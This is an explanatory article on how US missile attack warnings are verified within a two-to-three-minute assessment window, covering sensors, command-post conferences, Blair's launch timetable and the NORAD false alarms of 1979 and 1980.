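# Verifying a nuclear attack warning in two to three minutes: procedures, false alarms and human performance

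## How a missile warning is raised and judged

A missile attack warning is a report that ballistic missiles are flying towards a country's territory. In the United States, the report begins with satellites and radars, passes through computers and appears on screens in several military command posts, where crews keep watch around the clock. From the first sensor report, the crews have about two to three minutes, called the assessment window, to make the first judgement that procedure requires. This judgement is a provisional assessment, which gives their level of confidence, well short of proof, that an attack is under way. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about 30 minutes to reach North America from Russia, and a missile from a submarine near the coast takes far less. Only the president can order a launch in reply, as the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* explains,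 and the president depends on what the crews report.

Nearly all the public detail concerns the American system. The fullest official description is *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), in which two senators investigating a pair of false alerts that June described the sensors, the command posts and the procedure for judging a warning. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), by a US Navy lieutenant, added a step-by-step model. The best guide to more recent practice is a partly censored 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines point by point. Hayes cautions that newer orders may have replaced the instruction, though he thinks the basic design still holds.

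### From rocket plume to screen

Infrared satellites detect the intense heat of a missile's rocket motor, which burns for only the first few minutes of flight. Computers compare the signal with the recorded signatures of earlier launches and treat a close enough match as a possible missile. In Marsh's sequence, the satellite relays its signal to a ground station, where a computer analyses it and shows the result to an operator. The station then sends a message to the command posts, which check that it really came from the station. Meanwhile, the sensors keep following the object and sending updates.

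The 2011 instruction divides the same work into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking out a launch from background noise. Discrimination means working out whether the launch threatens anyone the system protects, since most missile launches are tests or attacks in other countries' wars. Notification means sending the result to the command posts by computer link or voice.

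After the main motor burns out, there is much less heat to detect, so ground radars become the main instruments. A radar sends out radio waves and times the echoes to track the missile or warhead itself. A computer can then use the track to work out the launch point, likely impact point and arrival time. But the missile must first climb into the radar's field of view, which takes minutes, and longer if it flies low.

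The table shows the sensors of the early 1980s. Its last column gives the routing Hart and Goldwater describe, which made a big difference to what a crew could check.

| Sensor | What it mainly detected | Where its data went in 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared satellites | Heat from rocket motors, on land or at sea | Directly to all four command posts |
| Pave Paws radars (Massachusetts and California) | Submarine missiles off the east and west coasts | Directly to all four command posts |
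| Ballistic Missile Early Warning System radars (Greenland, England, Alaska) | ICBMs coming over the Arctic | NORAD first |
| Two older radars in Florida | Submarine missiles from the Gulf of Mexico | NORAD first |
| Perimeter Acquisition Radar (North Dakota) | ICBMs late in their flight | NORAD first |
| Cobra Dane radar (Aleutian Islands) | Soviet missile tests, and ICBMs | NORAD first |

### The command posts

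NORAD, the North American Aerospace Defense Command, is a joint American and Canadian headquarters in Colorado. Its commander makes the official assessment of whether North America is under attack, which goes to the US president and the Canadian prime minister (DeGering, 2016, *What is NORAD's Role in Military Cyber Attack Warning?*).

Strategic Air Command, in Nebraska, controlled the land-based bombers and missiles. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) now has that role. The Pentagon houses the National Military Command Center, which supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's most senior officer) as well as the president and the defense secretary. Its backup was in Maryland. Hart and Goldwater asked officers whether one command should both judge an attack and manage the response to it. None of the officers wanted that, but Hart and Goldwater found that hardly anyone had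 formally studied the question.

In 1980, each of the other three posts had two displays for satellite and Pave Paws data, one fed directly by the sensors and one showing NORAD's analysis of the same data. (Marsh also describes this arrangement, but elsewhere in her thesis she writes that the Pentagon and its alternate received only NORAD's summary.) Crews could quickly compare the two. If NORAD's display showed missiles and the direct one showed none, the fault probably lay in NORAD's processing or transmission. The other posts could not make this check for the Arctic radars, because they received only NORAD's version of that data.

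NORAD and Strategic Air Command changed some of this after June 1980. NORAD installed a display that showed its crew what it was sending to the other posts, which they could not see before. Strategic Air Command had told its duty officer to alert the bomber crews on any indication of attack. Under most conditions, the new orders required the officer to compare the direct data with NORAD's before alerting them.

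The routing of radar data has also changed. Space Operations Command's *HQ Space Delta 4* (2022), a directive for the US Space Force unit that provides the warning crews, lists the recipients of the ground radars' warning data as NORAD, the National Military Command Center, US Space Command and any other command that needs it. So NORAD is no longer the only listed recipient for the Arctic radars. Whether each post now gets its own unprocessed feed is not public. According to the disarmament group Global Zero (2020), satellite data go at once to the warning teams at NORAD, STRATCOM, the Pentagon and its alternate.

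The sensors are newer. Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022) lists two generations of infrared satellite, which crews at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado operate together. The radars at Cape Cod and in California, Alaska and Greenland now share one design, the Upgraded Early Warning Radar, and Hayes adds the English site to that list. The North Dakota and Aleutian radars remain in service.

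### Two physical effects

The United States checks for a launch using two different physical effects, the heat of the missile's motor and the missile's radar echo. The military calls this dual phenomenology. It helps because infrared sensors and radars are mostly fooled by different things. Sunlight glinting off a cloud can look hot from orbit but returns no missile-like echo. An old rocket body falling out of orbit gives a good echo but has no burning motor. When both kinds of sensor report the same launch, from the same place and at matching times, natural explanations are hard to find.

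Space Operations Command states in its directive for the unit that neither the satellites nor the radars can provide unambiguous strategic warning on their own. Confirmation therefore requires support from at least one other independent source that detects the missiles themselves. Checking the first source again does not count. An operator who calls the satellite ground station and hears that the launch is on its screen too learns that the message is genuine, but the satellite may still have been wrong.

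War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* describes another pairing of infrared sensors with sensors that detect nuclear explosions. The combined evidence would be very strong, but it arrives only after a weapon has exploded, so it cannot help a crew during the assessment window.

The weak point in this process is that its sources may not be independent. A common-cause failure is a single fault that corrupts several sources at once, so their agreement proves little. In June 1980, one faulty chip in NORAD's message equipment put false missile counts on screens in both Nebraska and the Pentagon. Using sensors that rely on different physics doesn't protect against a fault in the computers that handle both satellite and radar reports. Hayes finds a similar problem today in the warning systems for North America and for American forces overseas, which are formally separate but share satellites and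 ground stations, so bad data could reach both.

### Why the sensors raise false alarms

A false alarm is a warning of attack when there is none. The opposite error is a missed attack, in which missiles are coming and the system gives no warning. Writers define false alarms differently, which can greatly change the apparent rate. Marsh counts only displays that show missiles heading for defended territory, and she criticises an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for counting every conference that officers called to look at a possible threat.

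Some false alarms come from broken equipment, and better engineering can reduce those. Others occur even when a detector works as designed. Suppose a satellite's computer reports a launch whenever a signal *x* is stronger than a threshold *t*. The chance of a false report is the probability that *x* > *t* when there is no launch, and the chance of a miss is the probability that *x* ≤ *t* when there is one. Lowering *t* makes misses rarer and false reports more common. If the brightest natural sources are stronger than the faintest rockets, no setting of *t* removes both errors, because any setting low enough to catch every rocket will also report some natural sources as launches.

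False readings have many natural sources. Hart and Goldwater mention phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground that give infrared readings similar to a missile's. They call the balance between missing launches and flooding the crews with false readings "a continuing problem". The 2011 instruction lists the aurora, solar glare and interference, and states that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated".

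With a given sensor at a given moment, reducing false alarms increases the risk of missing a real attack, and vice versa. A better sensor or more time to watch can reduce both errors, so Marsh overstates the trade-off when she writes that one can never fall without the other rising. Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree reduces false alarms, but it leaves a real attack unconfirmed until radar detects it.

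The military balances speed against false reports differently for different jobs. For short-range missiles aimed at forces overseas, the 2011 instruction allows more false reports in exchange for speed, because a soldier loses little by taking cover unnecessarily. For an attack on North America, it requires warning that is "unambiguous" as well as timely. Hayes, following one of his reviewers, doubts that this is realistic, since information usually arrives degraded. In practice, the sensors stay sensitive and people throw out the false reports.

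### Conferences and confidence levels

Under the 1980 procedure, officers judge a warning on conference calls at three levels. The lowest is the Missile Display Conference, in which the duty officers of the command posts evaluate the sensor data together. According to Marsh, any of the four posts can call one. *Defensive Watch* (1985), an article by an Air Force officer in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes the Pentagon's centre starting the call while NORAD's command director contacts the sensor sites. Marsh writes that inside NORAD, one group of specialists asks the sites whether the indication is valid, while others check it against the catalogue of objects already in orbit (more than 4,000 at the time), solar activity, and intelligence about planned test launches. The conference ends when NORAD's commander judges whether the data show a threat, and nearly all of these calls go no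 further than this level.

If a threat seems possible, a Threat Assessment Conference follows. It brings in senior commanders, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and starts measures to protect forces, such as preparing bombers to take off before missiles could hit them on the ground. These measures are reversible because aircraft can return, although an adversary may notice them. The next level, the Missile Attack Conference, brings in the president. Nobody had ever convened one when Hart and Goldwater wrote, and Marsh reported the same five years later. The names may have changed since then, because the 2011 instruction refers to "National Event" and "National Threat" conferences.

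Public accounts disagree about which confidence levels a crew can report. According to Marsh, NORAD's commander can report low or high confidence. High confidence requires detection by more than one type of sensor, while a report from only one type gets low confidence if the site affirms that it is valid. Global Zero says the warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM have three options, "no, medium or high", and that the president is notified if they answer medium or high.

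On Marsh's definition, a crew could rarely report high confidence inside the assessment window, because the radars would usually have detected nothing yet, whereas Global Zero's account allows high confidence at the first report. The definitions may have changed since 1985, or confidence may also depend on the size of the attack. The Air Force officer's article allows for early action on "substantial single-source evidence", and Marsh remarks that many missiles are easier to judge than one, since a mass launch is hard to mistake for a glint of sunlight. A computer fault could imitate a mass launch more easily than sunlight could. Marsh is also inconsistent about when the president joins. In one place she says a Missile Attack Conference requires high confidence, and in another she says NORAD's commander calls one at either level.

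### What the time is for

The time pressure comes largely from the option to launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors detect an attack and before it lands, so that the attack cannot destroy them in their silos. US officials usually call this "launch under attack". Marsh reserves that term for a launch that waits for both kinds of sensor, but most writers do not. The quality of the warning matters so much here because missiles, unlike bombers, cannot turn back. The National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that publishes declassified records, traces long-standing worries among insiders, including the analyst Bruce Blair, that a failure in the warning system could set off an accidental launch.

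Whether two to three minutes is enough depends on what the crew has to finish in that time. The least demanding task is a provisional assessment, in which the crew looks at the information that has arrived, makes the calls it can and states a level of confidence, which can always be low.

Dismissing a warning means judging, with reasons, that it is false. One good reason may be enough, such as that the sensor that supposedly detected the launch has detected nothing, or that two displays fed by the same data contradict each other. A crew can find such evidence quickly if the fault produced any, but if the false signal is clean and consistent, there may be none until the missiles fail to appear on radar.

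A crew cannot confirm a real attack until the missiles fly to where a second kind of sensor, radar, can detect them, so confirmation depends more on physics than on the crew's skill. Until then, an empty radar screen is weak evidence either way, because the crew would see one both in a false alarm and in the opening minutes of a real attack.

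## Where the two to three minutes come from

The figure comes mainly from Bruce Blair, a launch officer for American Minuteman missiles in the early 1970s who later persistently criticized launch on warning. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out a timetable for an apparent Russian ICBM attack, from the launch to the first explosions in the United States.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
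|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the missile, and the data go to crews at NORAD, STRATCOM, the Pentagon and its alternate |
| 4 | The NORAD and STRATCOM crews must report their first level of confidence: none, medium or high |
| 4–9 | If the answer is medium or high, officers notify the president and call advisers into a conference |
| 9–10 | STRATCOM's commander briefs the president on the threat and the possible responses |
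| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles, and the crews confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president hears updates and deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president announces a decision and gives a code as proof of identity |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon sends the launch order |
| 20–22 | Launch crews check the order and unlock their missiles |
| 22–27 | American ICBMs leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

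The crew has three minutes between the satellite's detection at one minute and the report due at four. Blair gave the same figure in an earlier article, *A Rebuttal of the U.S. Statement on the Alert Status* (2007), writing that crews were supposed to produce a preliminary assessment within three minutes of the first sensor data and that events set off this procedure almost daily.

The two versions start the clock at different moments, which matters if the satellite is slow. If the deadline is four minutes after launch, a satellite that first detects the missile at two minutes would leave the crew only two minutes. If the clock starts when the first data arrive, the crew would still have three minutes, but its report would come later. According to TIME's *What If Hawaii’s False Missile Alert Had Been Real?*, the satellites' designers meant them to identify the launch site, trajectory and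 potential target within seconds. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, say only that satellites detect a launch "within minutes of liftoff". Two minutes is therefore a plausible lower figure for the assessment window, but Blair gives three.

### Why the deadline is so early

The timetable is easiest to understand by working backwards from the explosions. To get the ICBMs out of their silos by minute 27, the launch crews must start firing at about minute 22. They need the order by about minute 20, so the president must decide by about minute 17. Before that, officers have to reach the president, connect the advisers and explain the options. That leaves the warning crew three minutes at the start to verify the warning.

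Any extra time the crew takes therefore reduces the president's time to deliberate. Blair wrote in his 2007 rebuttal that in the two major American false alarms the crews took eight minutes instead of three, and that their superiors relieved them of duty both times. He cited no source. If a crew took eight minutes under the 2019 timetable, its report would come at minute 9, the calls could last until minute 14 and the briefing until minute 15. The president would then have two minutes to deliberate instead of seven, unless officers did some of these steps at the same time.

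This schedule is for launch on warning. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* points out that leaders facing other nuclear decisions may have days or weeks.

### What a crew can check before radar sees anything

On Blair's timetable, radar detects the missiles between six and eleven minutes after the first report is due, so the provisional assessment of an ICBM attack from Russia is based only on heat sensors. The crew cannot confirm the warning by then, but they can still look for reasons to doubt it.

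Verification can start with checking whether the sensors are working. Under the 2011 STRATCOM instruction, Hayes reports, each type of sensor is rated green if it covers at least 75 percent of the threat area, yellow if it covers 25 to 74.9 percent and red if it covers less. For missile warning overseas, units must immediately report any change in their operating status that they expect to last more than two minutes. A known fault could explain a strange signal and help the crew dismiss it. Knowing that the sensors work is less useful, because working sensors raise false alarms too.

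A second satellite is a better check. The same instruction counts an overseas area as fully covered only if it has "stereo" coverage, meaning that two satellites can see it from different angles. Two views locate the missile in three dimensions and help rule out reflections, since a glint that reaches one satellite may miss another. The crew has good reason to doubt the warning if the second satellite should have seen the launch but didn't. The warning is stronger if both saw it, though a fault in a shared ground station could still corrupt the data from both.

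Calling the other command posts has the same limit if they all got their data from one ground station. Hayes notes that two fixed ground sites sometimes process satellite data in parallel, commonly during scheduled transfers of control. Comparing their results at those times could reveal a computer fault at one site, but not a bad signal from the satellite.

The crew can also ask whether the pattern of missiles makes sense: how many there are, where they came from and which way they are heading. Some of this will be uncertain at minute 4, when the report is due. According to Blair, the motors of a Russian ICBM burn for four to seven minutes, so the missile may still be accelerating then. Its target depends partly on when the motors stop, so the crew may know the launch area and heading but have only a rough idea of the target.

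A very small attack seems an odd way to begin a nuclear war, which is a reason to dismiss a warning of one as false. But this is a judgement about the enemy's plans rather than the signal. Blair describes a plan that would be an exception, a "decapitation strike" on the president and the secretary of defense by submarines close to the American coast, which might first appear as only a few missiles.

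Political context has the same weakness. Calm relations make a warning easier to dismiss, but a crew can't count on them, and a crisis makes it harder to tell a false alarm from a real attack. In 2007, Blair thought that better relations had made both Washington and Moscow readier to discount a warning, and that the risk of a mistaken launch would jump in a confrontation. Relations have since worsened. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) describes Russian nuclear threats over Ukraine and how the diplomatic arrangements for reducing risk have eroded.

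The crew can keep checking after the first report, while officers contact the president, but it may get little new sensor data. The missiles' motors burn out between minutes 4 and 7, and radar picks up the missiles only between minutes 10 and 15. Neither kind of sensor has a good view between burnout and radar detection, which is when the president hears of the attack and receives the briefing.

Radar should then confirm or refute the warning at least two minutes before the president has to decide. On Blair's timetable, the president is called on satellite data alone but can have radar data before deciding whether to launch. If the radars detect nothing by minute 15, the crew has a much stronger case for dismissing the warning than at minute 4, provided that the radars are working and cover the missiles' path. An attacker could interfere with the radars. Postol (2022), in *Route to Armageddon*,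 uses a 1962 American test, a 1.4-megaton explosion about 400 km above the Pacific, to argue that such a burst could prevent a radar from searching the sky behind it for tens of minutes. Although the burst would hide the missiles, it would also be strong evidence of an attack.

### Missiles from submarines

A submarine can fire from much closer. Blair puts the flight time of enemy missiles at 12 to 30 minutes and says a submarine missile takes about half as long as an ICBM. The Federation of American Scientists estimates 15 to 30 minutes of warning for intercontinental attacks and "only minutes" for submarine attacks.

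The coastal radars can help earlier here, because a nearby missile rises above the horizon sooner. A missile at ground distance *d* from a radar comes above the horizon at a height of about

*h* = *R*(1/cos(*d*/*R*) − 1),

where *R* is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km, and *d*/*R* is in radians. At 1,000 km the missile has to climb about 80 km, which it can do while its motors are still burning or soon afterwards. At 3,000 km it has to climb about 780 km. These figures are only rough, because real radars look slightly above the horizon and the missile flies towards them as it climbs. But they show why radar might support a submarine warning within the assessment window, or shortly after it, when it could not do so for an ICBM launched from Russia.

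The crew's gain doesn't help the president. Blair's timetable doesn't cover this case, but his steps can be applied to a missile that reaches Washington in 12 minutes. If the crew still reports at minute 4, eight minutes remain. The launch order takes one to three minutes to go out, so the president must decide by minute 9 to 11 to send it before the explosion. Officers may not reach the president until minute 9. Depending on how quickly these steps are completed, the president has between zero and seven minutes.

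Radar coverage also depends on direction. The United States has closed its south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that this has left the country more exposed to missiles from the south. A crew judging a launch from that direction might have to wait longer for a second kind of sensor to confirm it, even if the missile's flight time were short. Cruise missiles could leave the crew no time to verify an attack. Blair expects that stealthy ones fired from submarines off the coast would probably escape detection all the way to their targets.

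### How far to trust the timetable

Blair had been a launch officer, and he told the National Security Archive that he had practised launch on warning "a hundred times" between 1972 and 1974. He later wrote a study of command and control at the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress. The Pentagon classified the study so highly that the archive has never located it. But launch officers receive the order at the end of the process, so he had no direct experience of the work of the NORAD crews who judge warnings. Neither of his two accounts cites a source for the crews' deadline.

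Blair wrote the 2007 article to persuade readers that both countries should take their missiles off high alert, and a short deadline helped his argument. Global Zero's description of the same procedure adds little independent support, since that group also hosts Blair's timetable.

The physical parts of Blair's timetable agree well with other evidence. The National Security Archive has published official estimates from around 1960 that the Arctic radars would give fifteen minutes' warning of a missile attack. This fits Blair's timetable, in which radar detects the attack at minute 10 to 15, leaving 12 to 20 minutes before the first explosions. A study by the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas estimated that satellites would give nearly 30 minutes' warning, which fits detection at about minute 1. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that satellite indications alone might be enough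 to wake the president, and in Blair's sequence the call also comes before the radar evidence.

Sources disagree about how long a launch takes. The McDonnell Douglas analysts allowed 11 minutes for launch crews to handle an order and another four to decode messages and transmit the command. If they were right, the president would have to decide by about minute 12 to 15 instead of 17, possibly before radar had reported. Blair, who had first-hand knowledge of this, told the archive that they were mistaken and that a crew needed three minutes at most. A 1975 report from the research organisation RAND is closer to his view, with missiles reaching high altitude about seven minutes after a president's decision.

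Official accounts neither confirm nor contradict the crew's three minutes. According to the 1985 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, NORAD's command director "quickly" tells the conference whether a launch is a threat, but the article gives no number of minutes. Hayes's account of the 2011 instruction includes no deadline for this judgement. The instruction contains ten measures of how well overseas warning works, but censors removed them. Hayes thinks they include the time from a sensor's detection to the report.

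In 2007 Blair was rebutting a statement by Christina Rocca, the American representative at the Conference on Disarmament. She had said that US nuclear forces had never been on "hair-trigger alert" and that the military had organised them to give the president "maximum decision time and flexibility". Blair replied by quoting General George Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, who said the system "powerfully biased" the president towards launching before the first warhead arrived. Rocca and Blair disagree about how much freedom the president has. Even if Rocca is right that the president may wait, Blair could still be right that the crew must report in three minutes.

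The government has deliberately left unclear how much freedom the president has in deciding when to launch. A directive signed by Ronald Reagan and published by the National Security Archive made it policy not to rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", while keeping Soviet planners uncertain about it. The Federation of American Scientists finds the same ambiguity today and says war plans contain elements of launching on warning, launching after the first explosions and waiting out the attack. Blair's timetable is best read as the schedule for launching on warning, the fastest of these options.

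### Other figures for the president

Some of the confusion about "two to three minutes" comes from writers who use the same words for a later interval, the president's time to decide. Their figures are not evidence for the crew's deadline. Jeffrey Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, a graphic for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, calculates that the president has "at best 2-3 minutes" to weigh the options. By then, the crews have used much of the 30-minute flight to establish whether the attack is real. QOSHE's *When it comes to nukes and AI* also gives the president two or three minutes, after confirmation and a briefing.

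On the Lex Fridman Podcast, the journalist Annie Jacobsen says the president has six minutes to decide and cites Reagan's memoirs, in which he called deciding so fast irrational. Blair wrote in 2007 that the president typically had twelve minutes, but his 2019 timetable leaves seven after the briefing. When the count starts could explain most of that difference, because a president reached at minute 5 would have twelve minutes until the decision at minute 17.

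Each of these estimates is the time left after the earlier steps, so a small change in one of those steps can change the estimate a lot. Lewis allows for a longer delay than Blair does before the president can choose. But Lewis, Jacobsen and Blair agree that the president has only minutes, and none of the estimates of the president's time contradicts the figure of three minutes for the crew.

### Russia, India and Pakistan

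There is much less evidence for a Russian deadline. Blair wrote that Russian crews run similar drills under "comparable deadlines", but he cited no Russian document and gave no separate figure. Missiles take about as long to fly in either direction, so his claim is plausible if Russia also wants to be able to launch before impact.

There is evidence that Russia plans to launch on warning, but it does not show how many minutes a Russian crew has. The National Security Archive describes Soviet strategy as largely undocumented. It says Soviet officials at first thought their warning systems too poor for a quick launch, but the option became more realistic by the early 1980s. Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet negotiator in the 1970 arms talks, had earlier said that new warning systems would let governments launch the missiles in their silos before an enemy's missiles struck. The archive also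 considers remarks by Vladimir Putin in October 2018 strong evidence that Russia plans to strike back on warning.

The political scientist Nathan Orlando writes in a 2026 article in the journal *Survival* that nuclear powers as close together as India and Pakistan would have even less time to react than the United States and Russia. The Russian-language outlet RTVI quotes the article at length, but the quoted passage gives no reaction time for India or Pakistan and doesn't describe their procedures.

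A missile on the most efficient path over a distance *d* flies for about √(2*d*/*g*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. This estimate ignores air resistance, the Earth's curve and the time the rocket takes to get up to speed. For 700 km, roughly the distance between Islamabad and New Delhi, it gives a little over six minutes, so an American-style assessment window would take up about half of the flight. Whether either country asks its crews to work to such a deadline can't be determined from the distance.

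### Hypersonic weapons and another "three minutes"

In the same article, Orlando writes that advanced hypersonic weapons and better ways of avoiding radar could cut the window to three minutes. As RTVI quotes him, this window is the time a country has for its whole nuclear decision, which he contrasts with an ICBM's flight of under 30 minutes. Blair's three minutes cover only the crew's first judgement. If Orlando's figure were right, the crew's work, the president's decision and the launch order would all have to fit into the time Blair gives the crew alone.

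Other writers warn that new weapons are shrinking the time available, but don't give a number. Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand* argues that new weapons may soon leave leaders too little time to detect an attack and respond. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* says that Russian hypersonic and anti-satellite systems have cut the time for checking an alert to its shortest since the Cold War.

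A hypersonic weapon could arrive within three minutes only if the attacker fired it from nearby. "Hypersonic" usually means faster than five times the speed of sound, and an ICBM's warhead already far exceeds that, at about 7 km a second. Even at this speed, a weapon covers only about 1,260 km in three minutes.

The other possibility is that the warning comes late. A rocket carries a glide vehicle up and releases it to glide towards its target. The vehicle flies much lower than a ballistic warhead, so ground radar detects it later. At a height of 50 km, it comes over a radar's horizon about 800 km away. At 5 km a second, it would cover that distance in less than three minutes. If radar gave the only warning, Orlando's figure would be about right for a target near the radar.

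But a long-range glide vehicle needs a large rocket, and infrared satellites can detect the rocket's heat just as they detect an ICBM's. If they do, the crew's provisional assessment is due as soon after launch as it would be for an ICBM, and would be no harder to make on time. Radar evidence arrives much later, however, so the crew might not be able to confirm the attack until shortly before impact, which may be too late to help the president.

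## Case records: false attacks created by computers, 1979 and 1980

Between November 1979 and June 1980, faults in NORAD's computers put false Soviet attacks on American warning screens four times. Declassified records show when crews took many of their actions, to the minute, so Blair's three-minute deadline can be compared with real events. Each time, someone doubted the warning almost at once, but it could take much longer to officially determine that there was no attack.

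| Date | First doubt | Official dismissal | End of precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Within 1 minute | Under 6 minutes or 8 minutes, depending on the source | No time given |
| 28 May 1980 | Within seconds | None needed | No precautions |
| 3 June 1980 | Almost at once | Probably 26 to 32 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 6 June 1980 | Almost at once | About 3 minutes | 17 minutes |

The times are measured from the first false display or alarm. Many come from reports to President Jimmy Carter by his secretary of defense, Harold Brown, who was accountable for the system's performance. Other records support Brown's times for the conferences and alerts in June 1980. His claims about how soon officers had doubts are harder to check, since they probably depend on what the officers later said they had thought.

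### A test on the live display, 9 November 1979

In 1979, NORAD was introducing a new computer system, the 427M, and testing its software on the machines that handled live warnings. NORAD's staff had seen the danger and asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of money, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Early on 9 November, data from a test simulating a mass Soviet attack appeared on the live display. The system treated the data as a real warning and automatically sent it to command posts in the United States, Canada and Britain.

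According to the National Security Archive, the false attack data came from software that NORAD was using to test the 427M, and nobody could explain how the data reached the live display. Many accounts instead blame a careless technician. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, for example, says a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The Archive calls this "wrong tape" story a distortion. NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger (1980), told the head of the Air Force that four months of tests had failed to reproduce the exact fault, which involved a device called the Message Generator Recorder. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

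Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House memorandum by the national security adviser's military assistant, includes Brown's explanation to Carter as an attachment. According to Brown, officials at Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the Pentagon noticed within sixty seconds that something was wrong. Their direct displays showed that the satellites were working and had detected no launches. The radars were also working and had detected no submarine missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way. NORAD's crew could not immediately tell that the attack was false and began the procedures for a mass raid, but they too saw inconsistencies after about a minute. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's duty officer called a Threat Assessment Conference, which judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

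Other accounts give figures of three and eight minutes. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation, three minutes is how long the test data flowed into the live system, so it doesn't measure how quickly anyone judged the warning. Eight minutes is the time from the data's first appearance to NORAD's formal assessment that no strategic attack was under way. Brown's figure of six minutes may be shorter because he was timing the conference's conclusion, or because the two measurements started at different moments.

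According to a headline on a National Security Archive page, as it now circulates, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". This contradicts both Brown and the Air Force Historical Foundation, and the word "no" is probably missing from the headline.

The eight minutes match Blair's figure for the two major American false alarms. Brown's account suggests that the crew could still have met a three-minute deadline for a provisional assessment, because they had good reasons for doubt after one minute and could have reported no confidence in the warning. It took longer for several command posts to agree and for NORAD to make the finding official.

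In the meantime, ten fighters took off as a precaution, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though neither the president nor the secretary of defense was on board. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews on the Great Plains receiving the warning and strapping themselves into their chairs, which they could have done without an order raising their alert level. Daryl Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, which contradicts Brown's account from the same month as the event.

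### How a chip turned zeros into missiles

The three false alarms of 1980 had a different cause. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A small computer called a multiplexer put the results of NORAD's analysis into this format. Hart and Goldwater report that a faulty chip in the multiplexer replaced some of the zeros with 2s.

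In binary, 0 is 0000 and 2 is 0010, so one wrong bit can turn a 0 into a 2. A space that should have read 000 could therefore read 002, 200 or 220. The chip corrupted different parts of the message at different times and did not always corrupt the messages to every post, so SAC might have seen hundreds of missiles while the Pentagon saw none.

NORAD's own screens received their information by a route that bypassed the multiplexer, and none of them showed outgoing messages. When SAC called to ask about an attack, NORAD's crew could truthfully say they saw nothing, even though their equipment was sending SAC the false numbers. The lack of an attack on NORAD's screens helped everyone doubt the warning, but it also made the fault harder to find.

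The chip cost 46 cents, a detail many reporters repeated. The evidence that it caused the false alarm was good but incomplete. Ford Aerospace, which had supplied some of the equipment, blamed the chip after an analysis, and several laboratories ruled out tarnish on its pins as the cause of its failure. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests, and Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside the sentence. There is less doubt that the message design contributed. If the line checks had used a different format from real warnings, a few stray digits could not have looked like an attack.

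The first of the three alarms came on 28 May. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, supposedly detected by the Arctic radars. The Pentagon's alternate command post also briefly displayed a large number of missiles. The screens cleared before anyone took precautions. NORAD began looking for the fault but had not found it when false missiles appeared again six days later.

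### Thirty-three minutes on 3 June

Brown's memo and a NORAD talking paper, Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), give the best record of the 3 June false alarm. The surviving scan of the talking paper is badly damaged. Its minutes fit the Senate report's starting time of about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, but its hours do not, so this timeline uses elapsed time and fills in the sequence from the Senate report.

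| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screens show two submarine missiles, then more 18 seconds later, and the count quickly reaches 200. SAC calls NORAD, which has no sign of a launch |
| Under 2 | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| Between 2 and 6 | SAC's screens clear, and the crews shut down their engines but stay on board |
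| 6 | SAC's screens show 2,020 missiles from the Arctic radars |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screens show 200 submarine missiles |
| About 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a Missile Display Conference. Soon afterwards, a display shows 220 ICBMs that have all landed |
| About 26 | The duty officer calls a Threat Assessment Conference |
| 26–32 | NORAD declares that there is no attack |
| 32 | The conference ends |
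| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

Air Force staff told the Senate investigators that all the command posts had recognised the data as false within minutes. They had three clues:

- The sensors had detected no missiles.
- The numbers did not follow any logical pattern that a real attack would produce.
- Different command posts were seeing very different attacks.

The first clue was available immediately. Brown wrote that the crews' displays showed the sensors' reports alongside the computer's output, so the duty officers knew from the start that the alarm was probably false. The other two emerged as the numbers changed and officers compared their screens by phone. Once a display showed 220 missiles that had already landed, even someone who knew nothing about radar could see the mistake.

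Brown explained that SAC ordered the bomber crews to start their engines as a precaution, which it took even when it knew the data were ambiguous, so that the bombers could escape if the attack was real. SAC's alert therefore isn't evidence that its officers believed the warning, and the length of the alert doesn't show how long they took to doubt it.

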